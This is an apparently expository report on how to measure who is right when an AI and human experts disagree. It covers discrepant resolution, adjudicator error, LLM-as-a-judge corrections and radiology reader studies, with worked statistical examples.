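If researchers compare a new test with an older, imperfect one and treat the older test as the truth, they count the older test's mistakes against the new one. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite a hypothetical test that detects 98% of the people who have a condition but appears to detect only 67.1%.

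Discrepant resolution was meant to solve this problem. Researchers run both tests on everyone, apply a third test only where the first two disagree, and correct the older test's result wherever the third test contradicts it. They leave the other results alone, assuming that when the first two tests agree, both are right.

The FDA objects to this assumption, and illustrates its objection with 220 invented subjects whose true condition is known.

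| New test | Older test | Subjects | Have the condition | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

Discrepant resolution examines only the nine subjects on whom the tests disagree, in the two middle rows. The new test is right about eight of them and the older test about one. After the correction, the new test appears to agree with the truth in 219 of 220 cases, or 99.5%, and to detect 45 of the 46 people with the condition, or 98%. It actually detects 44 of 51, or 86%. The corrected table still contains seven errors that both tests made, including six people with the condition whom both missed.

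The correction can also never make the new test look worse, because it can only turn conflicts into agreements. The FDA points out that even a coin flip, used as the third test, would raise the apparent agreement. It therefore advises against calculating accuracy from corrected tables. According to the FDA, researchers can estimate sensitivity (the share of people with the condition whom a test flags) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the test clears) only if the third test is a reference standard and they also apply it to at least some of the cases where the first two tests agreed.

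The practice does less harm in some settings. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* examined its use in comparing a genetic test for chlamydia with cell culture, the older test. The bias in specificity was small, and generally smaller than the bias from treating culture as the truth. But the estimate of sensitivity depended heavily on whether culture ever gave false positives. Hawkins and colleagues similarly found that neither the corrected nor the uncorrected figures are always closer to the truth.

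Manufacturers' studies still differ in how they use the third test. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* retested 62 conflicting results, could not resolve 34, and reported that agreement on positive results had "improved to 95.3%". *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also investigated its conflicting results, but did not use the findings to recalculate the test's performance.

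### What checking only the disputes can show

The FDA's objection concerns sensitivity and specificity. Accuracy in disagreement depends only on the disputed cases, so applying a reference standard to all of those cases measures it directly. In the FDA's example it is 8 out of 9, or 89%, and checking the other 211 subjects would not change it.

Checking the disputes is also enough to find the accuracy gap, because the gap depends only on them. The new test is right in seven more disputes than the older one, so its accuracy over the 220 subjects is higher by 7/220, or 3.2 percentage points. This matches the full table, where the new test is right on 212 subjects and the older one on 205.

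The same information tells us almost nothing about how accurate either side is. In the 1,000 invented cases, the AI is right in 20 disputes and the expert in 50. The AI's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 2%, if both were wrong in all 930 cases where they agree, to 95%, if both were right in all of them. The expert's could be anywhere from 5% to 98%. The expert is three points more accurate throughout, and narrowing the range requires checking some of the cases where they agree.

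Discrepant resolution with a true reference standard gives the exact difference in accuracy between two tests within a study, but not the ratio of their error rates. In the FDA's example, the difference is 3.2 points. Where the tests disagreed, the new test made one error and the older test made eight, which suggests that the older test errs eight times as often. But both tests were also wrong in seven cases where they agreed, so the totals are 8 and 15, and the older test errs less than twice as often. The FDA says that the method can show which test is right more often, "but you cannot quantify how much more". This is correct about the ratio, but too strong if it refers to the difference in accuracy within the study.

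The remark is also correct about other populations. Among people with the condition, the new test found five whom the older test missed, and the older test found one whom the new test missed. The difference in sensitivity is this net gain of four divided by the number of people with the condition, including those whom both tests missed. Here 51 people have the condition, so the difference is about eight percentage points. As the FDA acknowledges, someone who knew how common the condition was could calculate this difference without checking any concordant cases. They could then estimate the difference in a population where the condition is rarer.

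### Sampling, intervals and McNemar's test

In the 1,000 invented cases, the AI was right in 20 of 70 disagreements, or 29%, but another sample of 1,000 would give a somewhat different figure. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard measure of this uncertainty for a proportion, runs from about 19% to 40%. For the FDA's 8 out of 9, it runs from about 57% to 98%, so nine disputes are too few to rule out a side that is right only slightly more than half the time.

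To estimate accuracy in disagreement to within 10 points, a study needs about 96 decided disagreements. This number comes from the usual formula for a proportion, 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin², with p set at 0.5, the value that requires the most cases. If the AI and the expert disagree on 7% of cases, the study needs about 1,400 cases to find 96 disagreements. A margin of 5 points requires about 384 disagreements and 5,500 cases. The study needs more cases if disagreement is rarer, and at a rate of 2%, even the 10-point margin takes about 4,800. However, it needs the expensive reference standard only for the disagreements and a sample of the other cases.

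These calculations assume that the disputes are independent. If ten doctors read the same scan and all contradict the AI, the result is closer to one dispute than to ten, and an interval calculated from the number of readings will be too narrow.

McNemar's test uses only the disputes to test whether the two sides differ in accuracy. If they were equally accurate, each would win about half of the disputes, and the test measures how surprising the actual split would then be. The statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum. If one side wins 50 disputes and the other wins 20, the statistic is 900/70, or 12.9, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about three times in 10,000. *Diagnostic accuracy of LiquidArray MTB-XDR VER1.0* used the test to compare two ways of extracting DNA for a tuberculosis test, and excluded repeat tests of conflicting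 samples from the main analysis.

McNemar's test assesses whether accuracy in disagreement differs from 50%, but a significant result may still be useless to someone choosing between the two sides. If an AI were right in 5,100 of 10,000 disputes, the p-value would be about 0.046, which most journals would accept as significant, even though the AI was right only 51% of the time.

*A retrospective evaluation of the Euroarray STI-11 multiplex system* gives enough detail to apply both methods. This new test for sexually transmitted infections disagreed with earlier results on 53 of 313 specimens, and researchers ran a third test on 52 of these. The third test agreed with the new one in 34 cases, or 65%, with an interval from 52% to 77%. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.03. The direction of the disagreement mattered, as it did in the Singapore mammograms. The third test agreed with the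 new one in 17 of the 19 cases where only the new test was positive, but in only about half of the 33 where only the new test was negative. However, the third test used the same DNA preparation, so all three results could have been wrong together.

#### Weighting and concordant cases

If researchers check a larger share of some kinds of disagreement than of others, they have to weight the results. Hawkins and colleagues give an invented example of 3,000 specimens, in which only the new test is positive for 600 and only the older test is positive for 200. Checking 200 specimens of each kind with a perfect third test shows that the new test was right about 80 of the first kind and 170 of the second. Pooling these results gives 250 out of 400, or 63%. But each checked specimen of the first kind represents three, so the new test would be right about roughly 240 of the 600 and 170 of the 200.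 That is 410 out of 800, or 51%, which almost eliminates its apparent advantage.

A study that deliberately includes more hard cases needs the same adjustment. *OpenMTB-Audit* drew 30 of its 50 cases from those on which AI systems had disagreed with one another, so its raw percentages do not describe ordinary cases.

Checking a sample of the cases where the two tests agree gives estimates of the remaining figures. In their example, Hawkins and colleagues also use the third test on 200 specimens that both tests called positive and 200 that both called negative. They estimate the new test's sensitivity at 95.6%, give or take 1.4 points, compared with 90% when the older test is assumed to be correct. This takes 800 uses of the third test, whereas comparing the new test directly with the third test would take about 1,450 for the same precision.

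Such samples work less well when shared errors are rare. Suppose researchers check 200 of the 930 concordant cases in the invented table and find two shared errors. This suggests about nine in all, close to the true ten, but the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 33, which would put the AI's overall accuracy between roughly 92% and 95%.

The FDA recommends that published results include the original two-by-two table, each measure as both a fraction and a percentage with its 95% interval, and separate figures for study sites and relevant subgroups. If a table comparing an AI with experts also showed the direction of each disagreement and how many concordant cases the researchers checked, readers could recalculate everything in this section.

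### Adjudicators who make mistakes

An adjudicator who errs at random pulls the measured accuracy in disagreement towards 50%. Suppose the AI is right in 29% of disputes and the adjudicator identifies the right side 90% of the time, whichever side that is. The adjudicator will credit the AI with 90% of the disputes it got right and 10% of those it got wrong, so the recorded figure will be 33%.

If the adjudicator's error rates are known, a simple formula recovers the true figure. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' answers, but the formula dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening. Let s be the chance that the adjudicator sides with the AI when the AI is right, and t the chance that the adjudicator sides with the expert when the expert is right. Then

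true accuracy in disagreement = (recorded accuracy + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

With s and t both at 0.9, the recorded 33% becomes (0.329 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 29%. The formula also works for an adjudicator who favours one side, because s and t can differ.

Researchers have to estimate s and t from cases where they know the answer, which adds uncertainty. Suppose they test the adjudicator on 100 disputes where the AI was right and 100 where the expert was right. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the margin of error on an estimate from 70 disputes then grows from about 11 points either way to about 15.

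The known cases also have to resemble the disputes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests what happens when researchers measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and apply them to another's. It scores judges by s + t − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.18 when judging answers by the smaller Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 when judging answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. A second judge, Mistral Large, showed a similar difference, so the gap was not simply due to Gemma favouring a related model. Because the correction divides by this score, a low value magnifies any mismatch in error rates. In one comparison of two models, the corrected estimate favoured the less accurate one with high confidence.

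#### Adjudicators who share the experts' mistakes

Adjudicators are usually experts themselves and may have learned the same consensus that the AI disputes. Suppose they repeat half of the experts' errors and make no others. In the 1,000 invented cases, the experts were wrong in 20 disputes, and the adjudicators would side with them in 10. The study would record the AI as right in 10 of 70 disputes, or 14%, when the true figure is 29%. Even an AI that was right in every dispute would score only 50%.

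*A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations in which an imperfect reference standard often biased the difference between two tests only slightly. Strong bias occurred only when the reference's errors correlated strongly with those of one test and not with those of the other. A panel of colleagues judging between a doctor and an AI could easily meet that condition, which would favour the doctor. The bias could also favour the AI, for example if the adjudicator were another language model with similar training data.

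The formula cannot correct for shared mistakes unless someone can measure them. In this example, s is 0.5 and t is 1, and entering those values would turn 14% back into 29%. But if other experts from the same field supplied the answers for the known cases, they would make the same mistakes, and the adjudicators would appear perfect. To detect the problem, researchers need evidence that does not depend on the profession's judgement, such as a biopsy, a formal proof or a later outcome.

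Without such evidence, researchers can at least show how the result depends on the assumption. A recorded rate of 14% corresponds to a true rate of 14% if the adjudicators repeat none of the experts' errors, 19% if they repeat a quarter, 29% if they repeat half and 57% if they repeat three quarters. Collecting more disputes would narrow the interval around 14% but would not show which true rate is correct.

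### Estimating without an answer key

Some statistical methods estimate accuracy from the pattern of agreement alone. A latent class model assumes that every case has an unobserved true answer and that each judge has some chance of getting it right. It then finds the error rates that best explain how often the judges agree. With two judges and yes-or-no answers, the model has five unknowns (how common the condition is, and each judge's sensitivity and specificity), but the four possible combinations of answers provide only three independent frequencies. With a third judge there are seven of each, provided the judges err independently once the true answer is fixed. Hawkins and colleagues call this assumption "highly questionable" in most cases, although later versions of the method relax it.

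The FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well and give very different estimates. For example, suppose one AI and two experts each judge the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases. All three agree on 870, the AI contradicts both experts on 50, and each expert contradicts both the AI and the other expert on 40.

- If all three err independently, the counts fit exactly when the AI errs in about 5.3% of cases and each expert in about 4.2%. The AI is then right in only about 3% of the 50 cases in which it contradicts both experts.
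- The counts fit just as well if the AI never errs, both experts make the same mistake in 50 cases, and each makes another 40 mistakes alone. The AI is then right in all 50.

It is impossible to tell from these counts alone whether the rate is 3% or 100%. The FDA recommends reporting the range of results from several models and assumptions. That range is most likely to be wide when an AI contradicts experts who agree, which is when people most want an answer.

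Without such assumptions, logic alone still gives weaker conclusions. Since the disagreement rate cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates, two judges who disagree on 7% of yes-or-no questions cannot both be more than 96.5% accurate. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, develops this idea into an alarm that goes off if no possible answer key would let every judge reach a minimum accuracy set by the user.

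In Corrada-Emmanuel's example, a group of researchers and GPT-4 graded the same 25 pairs of chatbot replies. For each pair, they could prefer the first reply, prefer the second or call a tie. The researchers gave these verdicts 5, 10 and 10 times, and GPT-4 gave them 4, 18 and 3 times. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that an alarm set at any accuracy above 46% on every type of verdict would go off. The printed counts support a weaker conclusion, because if the true verdicts were 6, 15 and 4, both graders could have been right on at least two thirds of the pairs of each type. Only an alarm set above 67% would therefore have to go off.

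Such an alarm cannot show which side was wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that it also cannot detect when judges agree on a wrong answer, and cannot establish that a question has a correct answer.

### Questions on which experts split

Many disputes have no agreed correct answer to score against. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) studied 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians judged whether a medical chatbot's reply met a stated criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

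Little of this disagreement comes from some physicians being harsher than others. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and differences between criteria for 15.8%, while the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict from the text which cases would divide physicians, but did little better than chance. Researchers therefore cannot easily remove contested questions in advance and have to ask several experts to answer each one.

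Missing information was the clearest cause of disagreement they found. Physicians split in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of cases with no labeled uncertainty. The rate was only 13.4% where the sole uncertainty was that medicine has no settled answer. Physicians may have agreed in these cases because they were grading replies, and could agree that a reply should admit the uncertainty. The labels for missing information and medical ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Still, if an AI and an expert fill the same gap in a question with different assumptions, both may be right, and supplying the missing information would be more useful than deciding between them.

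Only two physicians gave a verdict in 94.1% of the HealthBench cases, so when physicians disagreed, the result was usually a tie and there was no expert consensus for an AI to contradict. A third physician's verdict produces a majority, but that majority can be wrong. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* that researchers should treat an adjudicator's label as one more expert opinion, because another adjudicator might have chosen differently.

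Elangovan and colleagues show the effect on 500 chest X-rays, using the majority view of five radiologists as the truth. On whether an X-ray showed a support device, when all five agreed, three other radiologists matched the majority 98% of the time on average, and the AI model Gemini 3 matched it 72% of the time. When the five split three to two, the other radiologists matched the majority 67% of the time and Gemini 3 62%. The gap shrank from 26 points to five, although neither the radiologists nor the AI had changed. Accuracy in disagreement would have the same problem, because if adjudicators are close to guessing at random, each side will win about half of its disputes, however skilled it is. They therefore recommend reporting results separately by how strongly the experts agreed.

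Disputes that nobody can settle should be counted separately. In *NewsBench* (2026), a fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI had marked as false and experts had marked as true. In 60% of them, either the AI was right or the claim was genuinely ambiguous. Because that figure includes the ambiguous claims, it is only an upper limit on how often the AI was right.

For ambiguous test results, the FDA suggests calculating performance twice, counting them once as positive and once as negative. The same method works for unsettled disputes. Suppose an adjudicator could not decide 10 of the 70 invented disputes, and the AI was right in 17 of the other 60, or 28%. Counting the undecided disputes first for the expert and then for the AI gives a range from 24% to 39% of all 70.

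## Studies in which experts and AI judge the same cases independently

The most direct way to measure how often people and an AI are right when they disagree is to have them separately judge the same set of cases with known answers. The results still depend on which cases the researchers chose and whom they recruited. In several of the largest studies, most participants were not experts.

### Ten datasets and an independent tie-breaker

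*Beyond AI advice* reanalyses ten datasets containing 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. The person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases, and the AI was right in about 62% of these disagreements (21% of all cases, against 13% in which the person was right).

| Task | Who judged | AI's accuracy | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer (196 images) | 109 dermatologists | 80% | 33% |
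| Skin cancer (24 images) | 20 dermatologists | 83% | 35% |
| Bowel lesions on video | 10 experienced endoscopists | 79% | 20% |
| Bowel lesions on video | 11 less experienced endoscopists | 79% | 25% |
| Tone of beer reviews | 92 crowd workers | 84% | 30% |
| Tone of book reviews | 91 crowd workers | 84% | 22% |
| Fake hotel reviews | 80 crowd workers | 87% | 49% |
| Deepfake videos | 304 crowd workers | 78% | 42% |
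| True and false headlines | 241 members of the public | 52% | 48% |
| Rearrest of offenders | 271 crowd workers | 67% | 38% |

Only the 150 dermatologists and endoscopists had professional training in their task, so the 62% mainly describes laypeople. The AIs are also old. A simple classifier based on word counts judged the hotel reviews, and ChatGPT 3.5 judged the headlines. ChatGPT answered that it was unsure about 65% of the true headlines, and the analysis counts those replies as wrong, so in some of the disagreements over headlines the person gave a verdict and ChatGPT did not.

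For two of the datasets, the paper also gives the people's accuracy, which is enough to apply the identity. On hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and the crowd workers 51%, and the AI was right in about 87% of their disagreements. These two figures match because the workers were close to guessing, and someone who guesses contradicts right and wrong answers equally often. On book reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and the workers 88%, and the AI was right in only about 41% of the disagreements. The two AIs were almost equally accurate but the two groups of workers were not, so how often an AI is right in disagreements depends on the people it is compared with as well as on the AI.

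The paper uses these data to compare two ways of settling a dispute. In the usual one, a person sees the AI's answer and decides whether to accept it. In the alternative, the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and the AI answer separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person, who has seen neither answer, decides. The researchers simulated this procedure, including the tie-breaks, by pairing people who had judged the same case without help.

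| Share of disputes settled correctly | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person who saw the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| Independent second person | 71% | 47% |

The second person had no earlier answer to defend and sided with the AI much more often than people who saw its advice. This led to more errors when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right more often, so the second person was more accurate on balance. The tie-breaking procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall.

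However, tie-breakers did no better than the AI in these disputes. In 1,000 cases at the average rates, the AI would be right in 210 disputes and wrong in 130. People who saw its advice would settle about 175 of the 340 correctly, and independent tie-breakers about 210, the same as someone who always sided with the AI. Results varied by dataset. Where people with advice beat the AI, the tie-breaking procedure did better still, but where they did worse than the AI, it only narrowed the gap.

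The second opinion does help to show when the AI is likely to be right in a disagreement. At the same rates, the AI is right about 68% of the time when the second person sides with it, and about 50% of the time when the second person sides with the first. The AI was right in 77% of all cases and people in roughly 69%, so the second figure would be about 40% if their mistakes were independent. It is probably higher because people tend to err on the same cases.

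The benefit of the procedure also depends on how accurate the person and the tie-breaker are. Among people who judged the same cases with and without advice, those in the bottom third for unaided accuracy were 8 points more accurate with the procedure than with AI advice, while those in the top third were 1.9 points more accurate. But anyone whose tie-breaker came from the bottom third did slightly worse than with AI advice. On the hotel reviews, where the workers' accuracy was close to chance, the procedure was 6 points less accurate than showing people the AI's verdict and its accuracy.

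These percentages are approximate. In four of the ten datasets, different people answered with and without advice, so the researchers inferred how often people switched by comparing the groups. Real tie-breakers would also know that they were settling a dispute, which could change how they judge it.

### Crowd workers against language models

Two 2026 papers on human-AI complementarity studied newer systems, and both used paid volunteers from Prolific, a recruitment website for online studies. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, published in May, compared more than 420 of them with GPT-5-mini on questions from nine existing test sets. The human answer to each question was the majority answer of three to five people, and the model's was its most common answer in 20 attempts. Some questions were on graduate-level science, and the paper calls the volunteers "naïve humans".

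On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The paper reports that only the humans were right on 8.9% of items. If that share applies to the same 952 questions, then only the model was right on 27.9%, both were right on 41.0%, and neither was right on 22.2%. The model would then have been right on 76% of the questions that exactly one side got right.

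The model's accuracy in disagreements could be lower than 76%, because many questions had more than two possible answers. If the two sides always gave different answers when both were wrong, the model would be right in only 47% of their disagreements. The gap between the two estimates is largest for hard questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, the people were right 12.5% of the time and the model 19.3%, so both were wrong on at least 68% of the questions. When they disagreed there, usually neither would have been right.

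The people did better than the model on only one test set, Hidden Agenda, where the task was to detect deception (83.3% against 81.7%). The model's largest lead was on BIG-Bench, a varied set of reasoning tasks, where it was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 29.7% for the people.

The October paper by Shi and colleagues compared its three-person committees with both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini alone was right on 14.2% of items and the committee alone on 13.2%, so Gemini was right in 52% of the cases where only one of them was, close to the 55% for Sonnet.

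Those averages cover eight different tasks. For a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, the paper gives each side's accuracy on every dataset and the share of items that at least one side got right. These three numbers are enough to calculate how often both sides were right, only one or the other was, and neither was.

| Dataset | Both right | Only Qwen right | Only the committee right | Both wrong | Qwen's share of items one side got right |
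|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences between chatbot replies (Attune) | 25% | 16% | 21% | 38% | 43% |
| Reasoning (BBEH-Safety) | 24% | 17% | 16% | 43% | 51% |
| Cultural knowledge (CulturalBench) | 51% | 10% | 20% | 19% | 34% |
| Factual lookup (FACTS) | 7% | 1% | 74% | 18% | 2% |
| Lies told by AI (Liar's Bench) | 30% | 7% | 17% | 46% | 29% |
| Bias and fairness (Diff-Aware) | 21% | 28% | 17% | 34% | 62% |
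| Unsafe plans (SafeAgentBench) | 71% | 6% | 14% | 9% | 30% |
| Sabotage by AI agents (SHADE-Arena) | 41% | 23% | 20% | 16% | 53% |

Qwen's share ranges from 2% to 62% against committees recruited in the same way. The 62% is based on only 26 items, with a 95% interval of about 43% to 78%. The 2% is based on 180 items and is much more precise, but it probably reflects access to information more than skill. The FACTS questions come from a test of web search, and Qwen apparently answered them from memory. Most of the instructions to raters did not say whether they could look things up, and it is not known how many did.

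Shi and colleagues also measure shared errors. The committees and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of items, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41 on held-out items, whereas the correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors was 0.60. The higher correlation between the two models is a reason to be cautious about letting one language model settle another's disagreements with people.

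How the tasks were chosen also affects these results. Shi and colleagues accepted a dataset only if a screening model scored below 70% on it, because a near-perfect model leaves people little to correct, and they rejected several on which the model scored around 95%. The May paper left SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, out of its main comparison because GPT-5-mini scored 98.3% on it and the people 81.7%. These scores imply that the model was right in at least nine in ten of its disagreements with the people. Both papers therefore lean towards tasks on which AI is weak, and an average over everything that people ask an AI would probably favour the AI more.

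The number of people who vote on each question can also change which group appears more accurate. Shi and colleagues at first had about seven unaided answers for each FACTS question but only about three from people who had AI help. The unaided group looked more accurate only because more people voted, so the researchers had to discard the older answers. In the May paper, the majority was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 43.5% for an individual volunteer.

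### Seven radiologists and a fracture detector

*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested a commercial AI on 336 X-ray images of 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta (brittle-bone disease). Seven radiologists with a special interest in children's imaging, five consultants and two trainees, marked the fractures without seeing the AI's output. Two consultants with more than ten years' experience jointly set the reference standard, finding 206 fractures.

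In 86 disputes, at least five of the seven radiologists contradicted the AI. The table breaks these down by the size of the majority.

| Radiologists who contradicted the AI | Disputes | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Five of seven | 30 | 5 (17%) |
| Six of seven | 30 | 5 (17%) |
| All seven | 26 | 0 |

The 95% interval is about 6% to 20% for the overall 12% (10 of 86) and 0% to 13% for the unanimous disputes. Both intervals are too narrow, because some children had several examinations and one difficult bone could produce several disputes.

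The AI might have done better against one radiologist at a time. It was right on 65% of individual fractures, and the average radiologist on 76%. If the two never made the same mistake, the AI would have been right in about 41% of its disagreements with a single radiologist, and any shared mistakes would lower that figure. The gap in accuracy was smaller (82% against 85%) when it was enough to notice that an image showed some fracture, without marking where.

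The radiologists later read the images again, this time with the AI's output. When one of them changed a judgement about a fracture to match the AI, the change was correct 64% of the time, even though the AI had been wrong in 88% of its disagreements with a large majority of the radiologists. This would be expected if the radiologists could tell, to some extent, when the AI was right. Their average accuracy per examination rose from 83% to 91%, but the study had no control group to show how much of the gain came simply from reading the images a second time.

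Earlier studies that the paper cites found the AI about 90% accurate on fractures in adults, but it was right on only 75% of the examinations here. The researchers think the likely reason is that its manufacturer had not trained it specifically on patients with fragile bones. The reference standard may also have helped the radiologists, because the two consultants who set it were also radiologists and may have made some of the same mistakes.

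### One mammography system and three grades of radiologist

In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, 17 radiologists in Singapore each read the mammograms of the same 500 women without help. A commercial AI system, FxMammo, judged the same images. Biopsies confirmed the cancers, and two years of follow-up or a biopsy confirmed the other cases, which is a stronger reference standard than another radiologist's opinion. Because every radiologist was compared with the same AI on the same images, the study isolates how the AI's accuracy in disagreements depends on which radiologist it disagrees with.

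The four consultants disagreed with the AI in 319 of their 2,000 readings (16%), and the four senior and nine junior residents disagreed with it in about 19% of theirs. The AI was right in 55% of its disagreements with consultants, 63% of those with senior residents and 67% of those with junior residents.

The 319 disputed readings by consultants involved only 145 women, so these figures are less certain than they would be with 319 independent readings. If each woman counts as one dispute, the interval around 55% runs from about 46% to 62%. Because that interval includes 50%, the data do not show that the AI was right more often than the consultants.

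The published numbers are also slightly inconsistent. The AI judged the same 500 cases each time, so combining each group's accuracy with its disputes with the AI should always give the same accuracy for the AI. It gives 84% from the consultants' figures, 81% from the senior residents' and 82% from the junior residents'. The two groups of residents were almost equally accurate (76.1% and 75.8%), so the four-point difference between 63% and 67% may not be real.

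### What happens when the disease is rarer

Half of the women in the Singapore study had cancer, because the researchers chose equal numbers of cases with and without it to get precise results without asking the radiologists to read thousands of normal images. In a screening programme, only a few women in a thousand have cancer. The published counts separate the women with cancer from those without, so they can be reweighted to match screening. The table is based on the assumption that the AI and the radiologists would perform on each kind of case in screening as they did in the study.

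| | AI right, half with cancer (as tested) | AI right, 10% with cancer | AI right, 0.5% with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against consultants | 55% | 29% | 18% |
| Against senior residents | 63% | 35% | 23% |
| Against junior residents | 67% | 37% | 25% |

At a cancer rate of 0.5%, the AI goes from being right in most of its disagreements with every group of experts to being wrong in most of them, because almost all the disagreements are then about women without cancer. When the AI and the consultants disagreed, the AI was right in 70% of cases where the woman had cancer, but in only 18% of cases where she did not.

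Whether the AI or the consultant flagged a cancer matters even more. At a cancer rate of 0.5%, the AI would be right about 1% of the time when only the AI flagged one, down from 67% in the study, and about 98% of the time when only the consultant did, up from 20%.

These estimates are rough. Hospitals can reduce the AI's false alarms by raising the score at which it flags an image, and radiologists may flag fewer women when they know cancer is rare. The healthy women in the study may also have been harder to judge than typical screening patients, since some had come for diagnostic examinations.

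The same calculation hardly changes the conclusion about the fracture detector. When the AI disagreed with the large majority of radiologists, it was right in 3 of 55 cases with a fracture (5%) and 7 of 31 without one (23%). Whatever the share of real fractures, its accuracy in these disagreements would stay between 5% and 23%. Enriching a study with diseased cases therefore badly distorts accuracy in disagreements when an AI is much better on one kind of case than the other. Researchers can check for this if they publish the disagreements separately for people with and without the disease.

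An AI that is wrong in most disagreements may still be worth consulting, because a missed cancer does more harm than a false alarm. If 100,000 women attend screening and 500 have cancer, then at the consultants' rates the AI would flag about 79 cancers that a consultant missed, and the consultant would flag about 33 that the AI missed. Finding those 79 would also mean looking again at about 7,900 healthy women whom only the AI had flagged. Accuracy in disagreement counts missed cancers and false alarms equally, so it cannot settle whether finding the extra cancers justifies the extra checks.

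*An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which Lunit's commercial AI, Insight MMG, and at least one human reader had disagreed. The cancers came from 1,829 mammography examinations with several human readings each. The AI had missed 15 and human readers 11. These counts don't show how accurate the AI or the readers are when they disagree, because the set contains no healthy women and a case was included even if only one reader disagreed with the AI.

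The cancers that the AI missed differed from those that human readers missed in a way that could help to settle disputes. The median size was 9 millimetres for the AI's misses and 21 for the human misses. When fourteen radiologists looked at all 26 cancers again, they rated the human-missed cancers very visible 26% of the time and the AI-missed cancers 17% of the time. Some of the human misses may therefore have been lapses of attention, which a second look prompted by the AI could correct. With so few cancers, only the difference in size was statistically significant.

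### Information that only one side has

Studies with independent judgements usually give the experts and the AI the same material, which often means withholding information from the experts. The seven radiologists in the fracture study did not know why each child had come for an X-ray and could not see earlier images, although the two consultants who set the reference standard could. The mammograms in Singapore also came without the women's earlier images or treatment history. Radiologists normally have this information.

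*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information about the patient that the AI had not used. The contextual information improved their diagnoses, but on average the AI's predictions did not, because the radiologists gave them too little weight relative to their own information and ignored the overlap between the two. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to assign a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI help.

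A reader study in which radiologists see only the images compares skill at reading images. When the AI and a radiologist disagree, the AI is probably right more often in such a study than in a hospital where only the radiologist knows the patient's history. The AI can also be right more often in practice than in the study, if it has searched records that the expert had no time to read. Before applying a figure from one of these studies to a dispute, it is therefore worth asking the expert why they disagree with the AI. If the reason is information that the AI never received, the dispute is unlike those in the study.

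## Reviews of discrepancies in hospitals that use AI

A hospital that runs an AI on its scans can review past cases where the AI and the doctor disagreed. Reviewers compare the AI's output with the doctor's report, list the mismatches and decide who was right. These reviews are closer to real practice than reader studies because the doctors had their usual information and the patients were the usual mixture of sick and healthy. But the reviews rely on records made for other purposes. Reports leave things out, and in some hospitals the doctor could see the AI's answer before writing.

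### Checking signed reports against the AI

Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, tested a commercial version of this routine on 25,104 chest X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre in the Netherlands. One program checked each X-ray for a few findings that could harm the patient if missed, such as nodules and collapsed lungs. Another converted the radiologist's signed report into a list of findings. The software flagged an X-ray if the image program found something that was not on the list. A radiologist who worked for the vendor, Oxipit, looked at every flagged case, and the hospitals' own radiologists then reviewed the ones this person thought important.

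The software flagged 5,289 X-rays, or 21%. The vendor's radiologist reviewed them in under five hours, about three seconds each, and found a clinically relevant miss in 47. The hospitals' radiologists confirmed 35 of these, or one for every 151 flagged X-rays. They rejected the other 12 because the finding was not clearly there (seven cases), was old and unchanged (three) or did not matter (two). The rate of confirmed misses varied with the type of finding.

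| Finding | Flags | Confirmed misses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule or mass | 3,869 | 25 | 0.6% |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid, as in pneumonia) | 1,757 | 4 | 0.2% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 169 | 6 | 3.6% |
| Misplaced device | 25 | 0 | 0% |

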